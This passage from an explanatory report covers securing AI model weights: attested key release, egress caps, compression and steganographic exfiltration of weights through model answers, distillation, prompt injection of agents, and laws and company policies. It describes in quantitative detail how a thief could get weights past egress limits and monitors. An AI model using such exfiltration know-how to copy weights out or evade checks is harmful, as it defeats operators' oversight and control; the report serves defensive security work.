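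An agent's account should also name the person responsible, the task and an expiry time. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why Larch's training data loads slowly. The agent could read the relevant code, run tests on a small model and propose a change. It could not sign that change, start a job on the training cluster or open a checkpoint, even if the engineer could. If it started other agents to help, it could give them some of its own permissions but no others.

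An agent can also follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page or document it reads, so no agent that reads outside material should have permission to run code beside the weights. For the same reason, an agent should not count as one of the two parties in two-party authorization. Two agents built on the same model could follow the same hidden instructions, so their approvals would not be independent. An agent can still be useful as an extra reviewer, especially for long programs that tire people out.

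Agents could also overwhelm the people who approve their requests. If 300 agents each asked for permission ten times a day, staff would have to judge 3,000 requests daily. It is better to set an agent's limits when it gets its task and have the system refuse anything beyond them. The engineer can then decide whether the task needs wider access and, if so, request it through the same process as any other user.

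## How can weights be kept from leaving approved machines?

Narrow permissions and second approvals reduce what an attacker can do with a stolen login, but an attacker may still steal one that reaches the servers holding the weights. Two other controls can protect the weights even then. With key release, the operator stores the weights encrypted and gives the key only to approved machines, so files copied elsewhere can't be read. An egress limit caps how fast data can leave, so a thief who obtains readable weights may need months to move them out.

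### How an approved machine gets the key

A separate computer, the key service, holds Larch's 32-byte encryption key and gives it only to machines that pass attestation.

1. Larch's developer encrypts the weight files and puts the key in a key service that it runs itself, so that the cloud company's administrators can't take it.
2. A server in the data center copies the encrypted files to its disks.
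3. A protected virtual machine on that server asks the key service for a random number that works only once.
4. The virtual machine creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The processor and accelerators sign attestation reports that tie together the random number, the digest of the running software and the temporary public key.
5. The key service checks the reports and applies the developer's own rules, such as which firmware versions and which individual processors it accepts.
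6. The key service encrypts Larch's key with the temporary public key and sends it. Only the virtual machine has the private key that can open it.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights as it loads them, and the key service records the release.

Without the temporary keys, an intruder on the network could forward genuine reports to the key service and intercept Larch's key on its way back.

Suppose an attacker steals an administrator's password and copies the encrypted files to a server abroad. That server can't produce an acceptable report, so the files stay unreadable. The attacker could instead run a copying program on an approved server, but the software's digest wouldn't match the approved list. However, if the stolen password also lets the attacker change the key service's rules, they could add the copying program to that list. Changing those rules should therefore require two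 people, as exporting the weights does.

### Outages, stolen keys and revoked firmware

If the key service goes down, servers that already have the key keep working, but none can restart. If 2% of 1,250 servers restart each day, a six-hour outage would leave about six idle. A power cut would be much worse, because every server would need the key at once. If the key service was in the same building, or its administrators needed the same cluster to log in, the administrators might be unable to restart anything. The developer should run the service at two or more sites and keep a backup key split among several people. It should not let the service release keys without checks during an emergency, since an attacker could then cause an emergency to get the key.

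The virtual machine has to hold the key in memory while it decrypts the weights. A bug in the serving software, or a device on the memory connection, could expose it. An egress limit can't prevent the theft, because a 32-byte key would cross a 1 Mbit/s line in about a quarter of a millisecond. But a thief also needs the encrypted files, so the operator should guard those too. If each site uses a different key, a key stolen from Site A won't decrypt a copy from Site B. After a leak, the developer can encrypt the files again with a new key, but the thief can still read any copy taken earlier.

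If NVIDIA revokes firmware version 11 because of a serious flaw, the key service can refuse new requests from accelerators that run it, but a server that already has the key keeps it. The developer can make the key expire after a day, so that the virtual machine has to attest again or erase both the key and the weights. An intruder who controls the virtual machine could prevent the erasure, so the only sure method is to switch off the server. If the whole cluster ran version 11, switching off every server would shut down the service, and the developer would have to decide whether the flaw was worse than the outage.

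### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

Key release is especially attractive to a model owner whose weights run on a customer's own machines, where otherwise only a contract prevents copying. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released an open standard for this situation in September 2026, called the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). The owner approves the conditions that a machine must meet, and the weights stay encrypted until the machine proves that it meets them, through an exchange much like the one above. The owner can withdraw access if conditions change.

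OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in two public clouds. The public demonstration is much less convincing because it runs the key service and the customer's workload in one ordinary Python program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 checks in the public test suite pass, but they use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU. Passing them shows only that the code follows its own rules. To find out whether a real server would be accepted or refused, the owner has to test the server it plans to use, ideally with some deliberate failures such as outdated firmware or a reused random number.

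As Pogorelec notes, a valid signature also can't show whether it came from an authorized machine or from an attacker who has extracted that machine's signing key. OPAQUE acknowledges this and points to the research on physical attacks. The risk is particularly high here because the customer has the server in its own building and can open it at any time. The TEE.fail attack needed less than $1,000 of equipment. The standard should make casual copying by a customer much harder, but an owner who would be ruined by losing a model still needs to control who has physical access to the servers.

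### Time equals size divided by rate

Key release does nothing about a thief who exploits approved software after it has decrypted the weights. An egress limit is meant for that situation, and it works because weights are unusually large:

time = size / rate

A terabyte takes about 22 hours to leave the data center at 100 Mbit/s and about 93 days at 1 Mbit/s. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that a cap on outbound data limits theft over the network no matter how the attacker got in. If only 10 GB leaves the building, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB this way.

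The extra time helps only if someone is looking for theft. If the security team has a 1% chance of noticing the theft on any given day, its chance of noticing is about 1% during a 22-hour transfer and 61% during a 93-day transfer. If nobody ever notices, even a 1 Mbit/s line can carry almost 4 TB in a year.

An intruder who controls a server can turn off any limit on outgoing data that the server's own software enforces. A separate device should therefore enforce the limit, or the link itself should be physically too slow to exceed it. The limit has to cover all outgoing traffic together, because a hundred channels of 1 Mbit/s each add up to 100 Mbit/s. A data center has many such channels, including answers to users, logs, backups, monitoring data and requests to look up internet addresses.

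In a rented cloud, a thief might avoid the internet connection and copy the weights to another customer's storage over the cloud company's internal network. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists a separate control against this, which prevents anyone from writing weights to storage outside Anthropic's perimeter. Its April 2026 report on the model Mythos Preview describes automatic tests that check whether the network rules block traffic between machines that should not be able to exchange it.

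### How far can a thief shrink the model?

An operator compressing a model for users has to keep it fast to run. A thief can compress the model much more by accepting a damaged copy and repairing it later with some extra training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. Their program divided the weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a short list of patterns. It then did the same with the remaining errors. After decompression, the researchers trained the model briefly to restore its abilities.

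Compression reduced Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, to 1.15 bits per weight. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. Training to repair the damage from compression used a billion tokens of text, about 0.01% of the original training data. At 1.15 bits per weight, Larch would shrink to 144 GB.

| Copy of Larch | Size | Time at 100 Mbit/s | Time at 1 Mbit/s |
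|---|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint | 14 TB | 13 days | 3.5 years |
| Weights alone | 2 TB | 44 hours | 185 days |
| Four bits per weight | 500 GB | 11 hours | 46 days |
| 1.15 bits per weight | 144 GB | 3 hours | 13 days |

The last row may be too pessimistic. On the larger Qwen2-7B, the score fell from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits per weight, and to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits, although the repair training was much shorter. Brown and colleagues suggest that the biggest models may be the easiest to compress, and that a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model might shrink 160-fold. But they based that figure on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and did not test whether the model still worked. Nobody has demonstrated this kind of compression on a model like Larch, but it is plausible enough that an operator should account for the 144 GB copy when setting its cap.

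Encryption helps a little, because well-encrypted data looks random and can't be compressed. A thief who has the key but can't use it inside the data center has to copy out all 2 TB.

Brown and colleagues trained a model to make its weights harder to compress, but this made compression only 3% to 10% harder. They also tried regularly rearranging the weights, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. An attacker could realign a single layer with little compute, but recovering the whole model was much harder.

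Their most promising measure was a hidden watermark that records when and where a copy of the weights was in use. Computing it for one layer takes a tenth of a second. It survived further training, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. If each site has its own watermark, the operator can tell which site to investigate when a stolen copy turns up, though the watermark can't prevent the theft.

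### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A public AI service can't cap its outgoing data below the volume of answers it sends to users. If it produces a million tokens per second at four bytes each, it sends 4 MB per second, enough to carry a terabyte out in under three days.

An intruder can't simply replace the answers with weights, because users would complain. But altered serving software could hide data in answers that look normal, a technique called steganography. For example, it could write "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. The attacker would then collect the hidden data through ordinary user accounts. Brown and colleagues cite research that hid up to five bits in each word, roughly a tenth of the space the word takes up. They estimate the time for a theft as:

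days = compressed size / (data per user per day × attacker's accounts × hidden share)

They assume a model with 1.8 trillion parameters and an attacker who controls up to 200,000 of 100 million accounts. With their figures, the formula gives these results.

| What each user receives per day | Uncompressed model | Model compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| Text and one image | 4 months | 4 days |
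| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

The thief also has to remain undetected. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day, in which case the text-only theft would succeed 0.2% of the time without compression and 83% of the time with it. At 1% a day, the success rate with compression would fall to 15%. The number of accounts matters just as much. With 2,000 accounts instead of 200,000, the six months in the first row would become about 51 years. Checking customers' identities and limiting each account's usage may therefore help more against this attack than a tighter cap on the whole building.

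Speech, images and video are dangerous because they can hide a lot of data. Brown and colleagues suggest putting the software that produces them on separate machines and limiting the connection between those machines and the servers that hold the language model's weights. The language model then sends only text, so the first row of the table applies.

The operator can also check the model's answers for hidden data, as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes. An answer depends on the prompt, the weights and the random numbers that the software uses to choose among likely words. If the operator records those numbers, a trusted machine elsewhere can generate some of the answers again and compare them. If an intruder has swapped words in an answer to carry a message, the two versions won't match. Different chips can also give slightly different results, so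 a thief could still hide some data in small differences. But hiding a whole model in text takes millions of answers, so checking even one in 10,000 would give the operator many chances to catch the thief. The method does not help if the model is supposed to reveal its weights, since the repeated answer would reveal them too.

In October 2026 Anthropic said it had built a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all of its internal token traffic. The signatures have so far revealed one extremely rare, harmless fault.

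### What may cross the edge of a weight enclave

The SL5 draft relies heavily on egress limits. Thiergart and colleagues propose using hardware to cap the data leaving each weight enclave, so that the limit holds even if every other defense fails and nobody notices the theft. Their main stated assumption is that the model is much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. If it isn't, the operator needs other controls.

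Whether that is true depends on who uses the model. If 1,000 researchers each read 50,000 tokens of Larch's output a day, the total would be 200 MB a day, and the 500 GB copy would take almost seven years to leave. But the draft is meant for companies close to automating AI research, which may have far more AI agents than human readers. If 10,000 agents outside the enclave each received 50 tokens per second from the model, the total would be 2 MB per second, and the same copy could leave in about three days. The assumption is clearly false for a public service like the one above.

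Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to send less data out of the enclave. An operator can move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, or have the enclave summarize results before releasing them. It can also remove the model's "thinking" tokens, the working notes it writes before an answer. If those made up 90% of the agents' traffic, removing them would extend the three days to 29. The model could also write only a general plan for an experiment and leave the details to weaker models outside.

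*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* extends this idea. Text is much easier to compress than weights, so an operator can compress the answers and set a stricter cap. For the most capable models, a weaker "gateway" model outside the protected zone would write the full answer and could send the stronger model only short questions. Ten yes-or-no replies total ten bits, while an answer of 500 tokens at four bytes each takes 16,000 bits. The quality of the final answer would depend on whether the gateway model asked the right questions.

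The draft does not yet set a number for the cap. It also does not specify whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

### Anthropic's limits since May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", one of more than 100 security measures. The controls limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights, and security systems can block transfers that use an unusual amount of bandwidth. Anthropic expected to lower the limits until even an attacker deep inside its systems would find it very hard to get the weights out before being caught.

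The company also said the work forced it to understand how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks. Other operators will probably spend much of their effort on gaining this understanding, because nobody can safely lower a cap to 1 Mbit/s without knowing which backups, logs and customer services would stop working.

The controls were still in place in 2026. Anthropic's February report lists them first among ten notable measures and says they are meant to make a large theft slower and easier to detect. The report gives no rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. It also says the security program as a whole is not designed to stop states with novel attack methods, or insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says egress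 limits were again among the ten controls in the company's August report. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so the limits may have weaknesses that the public version leaves out.

Anthropic has been less sure about full isolation. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype isolated environments and run workloads in them, mainly to learn how much they would reduce productivity, but had not given them matching physical security. The company now plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future" and has begun putting the necessary controls into production.

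### Training at several sites

A strict cap conflicts with training one model in several data centers. Suppose two sites each train a copy of Larch on different data and regularly combine what the copies have learned. At two bytes per parameter, each site has to send 2 TB per exchange. Exchanging every ten seconds would require 1.6 Tbit/s in each direction. At 1 Mbit/s, a single exchange would take 185 days.

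Developers can compress the exchanges and make them less frequent, but this doesn't remove the conflict. Sending 20 GB once an hour still requires about 44 Mbit/s, and a thief with access to that link could take the 500 GB copy in about 25 hours.

The SL5 draft bans network connections between enclaves, so any transfer above the cap has to travel on encrypted drives. A courier who delivers 2 TB once a day moves as much data as a 185 Mbit/s connection. As a speculative example of training that could run this way, Thiergart and colleagues mention reinforcement learning in which the sites combine their results once a day. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and learns from its scores, so each site can do a lot of work on its own. Ordinary training combines results every few seconds and would need a very different method to work with daily deliveries.

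The drives also create a new way to steal a model. An operator should enter each drive in the catalogue, require two people to approve each shipment, and send the key separately once the drive has arrived.

Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether several encryption devices from different makers could make a long-distance link safe enough. Encryption would stop someone from reading the data along the way, but an intruder in one enclave could still use the link to send weights to a less secure site. The operator would therefore need to cap the traffic or check it very strictly.

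### One-way links and sealed modules

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a building designed from the start to serve trained models at SL5. It would divide its systems into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, which are links that can carry data in only one direction, for example because one end has a light source and the other has only a sensor. Ordinary network software relies on the receiver to confirm what has arrived, which is impossible over a diode, so the sender may have to transmit everything several times.

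A data diode that carries prompts into the protected zone can't carry weights out, even if an intruder has fully compromised the software. But the answers leave over another link, which can carry hidden weights unless the operator also limits and checks its traffic. RAND would therefore apply formal methods (mathematical proofs that a system follows its specification) to the rules on what may pass between zones. Such proofs are practical only for small, simple components, which is one reason to give the building as few features as possible.

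The building would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so it would not suit a company that updates its models every week. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The building is still only a design, though its parts work separately. RAND says an operator could build one today with proven technology, and it recommends starting detailed design and prototyping.

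A secure weight module, which is further from being available, would be tamper-resistant hardware made specifically to protect weights. Ideally, readable weights would exist only inside the module, and opening it would destroy them. When Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank possible projects for *AI Security Priorities*, the module came eighth in importance and confidential computing, which operators can already buy, came fourth.

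Someone still has to design and build the module, and its size is a serious difficulty. A device that protects only an encryption key can be as small as a thumbnail, but Larch needs at least 11 accelerators just to hold its weights. If they were all sealed in one box, it would need cooling for many kilowatts of heat, and nobody could open it for repairs. If each accelerator had its own sealed module, the modules would have to encrypt everything they sent one another.

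### Copying a model through its answers

Neither barrier stops a distillation attack, which needs only the answers that the approved machine is meant to send out. The attacker needs so little data that an egress limit hardly matters. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and they noticeably improve another model's ability in areas such as coding, hacking or biology. If each transcript had 20,000 tokens, the set would take up 800 MB. It could leave through a 1 Mbit/s line in under two hours, and the public service described above would produce that much text in less than four minutes.

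The defenses have to change what the answers contain or who can collect them. Anthropic summarizes its models' thinking before users see it. For Claude Fable 5, it also had a smaller model shorten the remarks the model writes between actions, because these would help a copy learn how to work through a task. ai.rud.is reports that in Anthropic's tests, the measures clearly reduced what a copy gained in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. In August, Anthropic described them as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, gives a more optimistic assessment, citing early evidence that the company's new methods have cut the data attackers collect by around 90% to 99%.

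Better defenses against distillation may make weights more attractive to steal, because a competitor who can no longer learn enough from a model's answers has more to gain from taking the files. Anthropic's August report gives this as one reason why protecting weights will become harder.

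## What do laws, standards and company policies require, and what has been put in place?

Most of the controls described so far are optional. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States deal with model weights only briefly, and they mostly bind AI developers, who may not run the machines that hold the weights. General cybersecurity laws, such as the European Union's NIS2 directive, apply to many cloud and data center companies but do not mention model weights.

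| Law | Whom it binds | What it requires for weights | Status in December 2026 | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Adequate security for the model and its physical infrastructure | In force, with enforcement since August 2, 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million | Publishing security practices and following them | In force since January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
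| New York's RAISE Act | Similar developers active in New York | Nearly the same as California | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| Section 1513 of the US defense law for 2026 | Contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon | Following a security framework that the Pentagon has to write | Enacted, but the framework does not appear to be public yet | Not specified |

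If Larch's developer rents its machines from a cloud company, the European and state laws affect that company only through its contract with the developer, because they bind the developer. Section 1513 would bind the cloud company directly, but only for AI that the Pentagon acquires.

### A registry of every device that holds weights

The AI Act requires adequate security but doesn't define it, and a code of practice supplies the detail. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing is voluntary, but developers who sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while others have to show it in another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on weights. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories, but the Act still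 applies to it.

The final text of that chapter, from the European Commission (2025), calls for a "secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored", with the stated aim of accountability for all stored copies. This matches the locations and devices field in Larch's catalogue entry, but the code has no equivalent of most other fields, such as digests, parent models and retention dates. It also doesn't include a test of whether the registry is complete.

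The registry is for "unreleased" parameters, which include those of a model that customers can use only through a paid service. This is because signatories have to protect a model until they either publish its parameters for download or securely delete them.

Several other measures in the code resemble controls from earlier sections:

- Software should raise an alert when someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage.
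- Stored weights should have 256-bit encryption, with the keys in a dedicated security chip.
- Software should decrypt weights only into memory that loses its contents without power. A crash report that saved readable weights to disk would break this rule.
- Only necessary people and programs should have access, and the company should review the list at least every six months.
- Staff and contractors who could reach the weights should undergo background checks.

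The code also calls for confidential computing with attestation, but only "as appropriate". This gives developers a lot of room to leave it out, since it can slow training considerably. The code has no specific rules for the firmware of accelerators, management controllers or network cards. A developer could follow every listed measure and still run Larch on a server with the MegaRAC flaw, as long as its general process for installing updates looked reasonable.

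The code lets each developer choose its target level of security. Each signatory must set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The code does not require any of RAND's levels and cites RAND's 2024 report only as an example of guidance that developers can compare their measures with.

Signatories can also replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same aim, if they justify the change to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. This flexibility is reasonable because data centers differ and a fixed list would soon be outdated, but it makes companies hard to compare, since two could both comply while preparing for very different attackers.

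A model is exempt from the security commitment if at least one openly downloadable model is more capable, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing it. That makes sense, but it doesn't account for tampering. A hospital that relies on an older, exempt model could still suffer if an intruder altered it.

Developers describe their security goal and measures in a report to the AI Office before they put a model on the market. They also have to include any outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows. But the code calls for outside reviews only if the company's own expertise is inadequate, so a company that considers its expertise adequate may have none to include.

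The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office can request documents, obtain access to models, order corrections and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The 3% limit on fines would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. In a separate Q&A, the European Commission says that most of the relevant developers have signed the code and that the AI Office has held technical talks with them since 2025. Those talks may have improved security, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

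### California and New York regulate promises

California leaves even more to the developer. *California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized "modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This covers tampering and theft by insiders or outsiders, but the law sets no minimum level of protection.

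Companies have a reason to write modest frameworks, because a developer that keeps a small promise complies with the law but may break it by falling short of a bigger one. Still, a published promise now has legal weight, because a large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A developer that changes its framework significantly must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

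Developers may redact details to protect their security or trade secrets. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This is a sensible compromise, since a complete public description of the defenses would help attackers, but the public version can be too vague to test.

SB 53 covers only models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any later training. The law doesn't cover a model trained efficiently enough to stay under that threshold, however capable it is.

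SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but theft of weights or unauthorized access to them counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If someone copied all of Larch's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, that part of the law would not require the developer to report it. The developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code is stricter here and sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious security breaches, including the theft of weights.

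Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the weaker version of the RAISE Act that New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026. The original law would have required a yearly audit by an independent company and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers dropped both provisions and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The audit was probably the biggest loss for the protection of weights, because it would have let outsiders regularly check whether companies were doing what they said.

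New York's amended law takes its requirements for frameworks from California's, but will give developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services with broad power to write further rules; California's agency has no similar power. The department already supervises cybersecurity in other industries, so it could in principle ask for details that the law omits, such as how a developer counts its copies of model weights.

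New York removed its original law's protections for employees who report safety problems, while California has them. These protections could matter a great deal for weight security, because an engineer is more likely than a regulator to know that the catalogue of model weights is missing copies. In March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, but Cooley notes that they stand until Congress or the courts act.

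### A Pentagon framework that contractors are waiting for

The US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) is the most relevant of the four laws for data center operators. It requires the secretary of defense to write a security framework for the AI systems that the Department of Defense acquires. The law defines these systems to include model weights, source code, training data and training methods. Contractors that store or host any of these would have to follow the framework, even if they never trained a model.

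The framework has to cover insider threats, counterfeit parts, tampering, theft and continuous monitoring, and include ways of measuring progress. Its strictest requirements are for the systems that the most capable attackers would want most. They have to give those systems protection similar to that of the government's national security systems. The secretary must weigh the benefits of these requirements against how much they would slow AI development, so the final rules could be much weaker than this list suggests.

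Congress set no deadline for the framework and asked only for a progress update by June 16, 2026, according to *CMMC for AI?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell. The framework must build on existing programs, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether defense contractors meet security standards. CMMC began with a provision in the defense law for 2020 and took about five years to finalize.

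The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, announced on July 13 in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) that it had suspended the second phase of CMMC, which would have started on November 10 and required many contractors to pass an outside assessment. Contractors still have to assess themselves, and the department says it will enforce NIST's SP 800-171, a general standard for protecting sensitive government information on contractors' systems. An operator that wants Pentagon work can start with that standard, but NIST did not design it for model weights.

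Congress may add to these duties. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October bill, not yet law, that would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

### What the voluntary standards add

The laws contain so little detail that operators have to look for it in voluntary documents. Of these, the NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson is the closest to an official standard. The US government called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers in its 2025 AI Action Plan, and Guo and Tomlinson intend their analysis as groundwork for those standards. NIST accepted comments on the draft until September 25, 2026. The draft gives basic recommendations, not requirements that an auditor could check, and private companies would be free to ignore the final version too.

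The SL5 draft, from the SL5 Task Force, is much more specific. The task force is a nonprofit founded in March 2025, and its technical group has about 100 people from AI companies, government and data center companies. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1, from March 2026, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and new kinds of accelerator. The task force plans to cover more ordinary controls in later versions.

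Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, which suggests that it draws on knowledge of how AI companies work. But the task force notes that contributors don't necessarily endorse everything in the document. Their participation also doesn't commit either company to adopting it.

Operators could instead rely on general security standards, which most large companies already use. The Foundation for American Innovation examined several, including ISO 27001, SOC 2, SP 800-53 and SP 800-171, and concluded that they remain useful but were not designed for training AI models. For example, many are based on the assumption that the main danger comes from traffic entering or leaving the building, which a company can inspect at the edge of its network. In a training cluster, most traffic moves between accelerators, at speeds that make inspection impractical. Staff may also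 hesitate to stop a suspicious job because doing so can waste a lot of expensive computing time.

The foundation studied only data centers that train models and have a single owner and a single user. A cloud company with several customers must also keep them apart, so the gaps in its standards are probably wider.

The table compares the main documents on the controls that matter most here. RAND's row draws on its 2024 report.

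| Document | Catalogue | Hardware checks | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Registry of all devices and locations with weights | Confidential computing and attestation "as appropriate" | Only necessary people and programs; reviews every six months |
| California and New York laws | No specific rule | No specific rule | The developer describes its own practices |
| Section 1513 | To be decided | Must address counterfeit parts and tampering | Must address insiders |
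| Guo and Tomlinson | Automated logs wherever data moves | Root of trust against firmware attacks | Strict identity checks and permissions |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Weights only inside enclaves | Accelerators that attest and protect their own memory; acceptance tests | Two approvals and signed code |
| RAND | A few central locations; approval for each new copy at SL3 | Confidential computing | Few people; interfaces that resist copying |
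| Foundation for American Innovation | Checkpoint storage treated as a high-privilege system | Vetting of firmware suppliers | Isolated, closely guarded management network |

Of these, the EU code is the clearest on keeping a catalogue of model weights, and the SL5 draft is the strictest on hardware and access. None of them sets a minimum for how complete a catalogue must be, such as the share of copies found in a surprise search that should already be listed.

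An operator that starts with NIST's SP 800-53 and documents its controls in NIST's terms will probably have less to redo, whichever rules eventually become compulsory. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft as a set of additions to SP 800-53, and the Foundation for American Innovation recommends the same approach, beginning with NIST's controls for high-impact systems. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to use NIST's publications as far as possible.

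### Anthropic's hundred controls

Companies publish many security promises and reports on their own progress, but very few independent checks. Anthropic has probably published more than most, so it is a useful case for judging how far such documents can be trusted.

Anthropic's program of more than 100 controls, announced in May 2025, was part of its "ASL-3" standard, the protections it requires for models that could help someone make biological or similar weapons. Besides the egress limits, the announced controls included two-party authorization for access to weights, stricter management of software changes, and allowlists of approved programs on employees' computers. These closely resemble the measures RAND recommends, and other high-security organizations already used several of them.

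The program is mainly meant to stop capable attackers who do not work for a state. About a week before announcing that it met the standard in its policy, Anthropic narrowed that standard to exclude sophisticated insiders who have or can request access to systems that process weights. Anthropic could argue that openly excluding these insiders is better than making a promise it can't keep.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy again, separating what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and introducing regular risk reports. Anthropic is now more candid about the limits of what one company can do, but under the new structure some of the most ambitious security measures depend on other companies or governments.

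The risk reports are still Anthropic's own account of its work. The company also holds ISO 27001 and SOC 2 certificates, for which outside auditors examine its general security practices. These certificates have some value, but the Foundation for American Innovation found that this kind of standard was not designed for AI training. The certificates don't show how many copies of Claude's weights exist or whether someone could steal them.

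### Could the landlord steal the weights?

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka argued on LessWrong, the forum he runs, that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. Anthropic had promised to protect its weights from corporate espionage teams, among other attackers. Its models run in data centers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all have competing AI businesses. People who control the building and the machines can access what runs on them, so Habryka argued that Anthropic's security could be no better than its hosts'. An espionage team inside one of those companies, with support from its executives, could probably take the weights.

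Jason Clinton, a senior member of Anthropic's security staff, replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections wherever it deploys its models, including in other companies' clouds, and has made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partners.

Clinton's reply answers the suggestion that Anthropic has lower standards for rented machines, but it doesn't show that those standards would stop a host that decided to steal. Habryka's technical point is stronger because a host could carry out the physical attacks on server enclaves itself. Anthropic might have contracts, inspections or special hardware that would prevent such attacks, but it has not described any publicly.

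The exclusion for insiders might cover a cloud company technician who has lasting access to a machine that processes weights, even though Anthropic doesn't employ them. If so, Anthropic may have kept its promise as written, but the promise protects against much less than most readers would assume.

A theft organized by the host's management seems unlikely, because Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic and any cloud company caught stealing from a customer would lose others. These incentives do little to deter a technician who secretly works for a foreign government. Operators should therefore let customers check the staff rules, repair records and hardware evidence that they would otherwise have to take on trust.

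### What other companies have committed to

Other companies have published policies that link security to how dangerous a model becomes. The table describes versions from 2025. California law now requires the companies it covers to review these documents every year, so some details may have changed.

| Company and document | Security commitment |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | A defined set of controls for models with "High" capability; at the "Critical" level, a halt to development until OpenAI has set a suitable standard |
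| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Recommended levels roughly in line with RAND's, from SL2 for several dangerous abilities to SL4 for automating AI research |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | Protection of high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insiders |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Access to high-risk models only for a small core team, with protection against hacking |
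| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Security sufficient to stop a motivated attacker who does not work for a state |

Google DeepMind's policy is the easiest to compare with an outside scale because it refers to RAND's levels. But it presents them as recommendations for developers generally, so reaching a threshold does not by itself prove that the company has the matching protection. xAI claims to already have the security it describes, which is more useful than a promise if true, but it has not published enough evidence for outsiders to judge.

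A good grade in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* shows that a company has a clear plan, but it provides little evidence of whether the company could stop an outsider from stealing a drive.

Specialist AI clouds, which mainly rent accelerators to other companies, usually rely on general security certificates. CoreWeave, one of the largest, has ISO 27001 and SOC 2 certification and uses smart network cards to separate its customers. A customer with valuable weights still has to ask how the company updates the firmware on those cards, who may open a server, and whether the customer can see attestation results for itself, because the certificates don't include this information.

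### Which security level have they reached?

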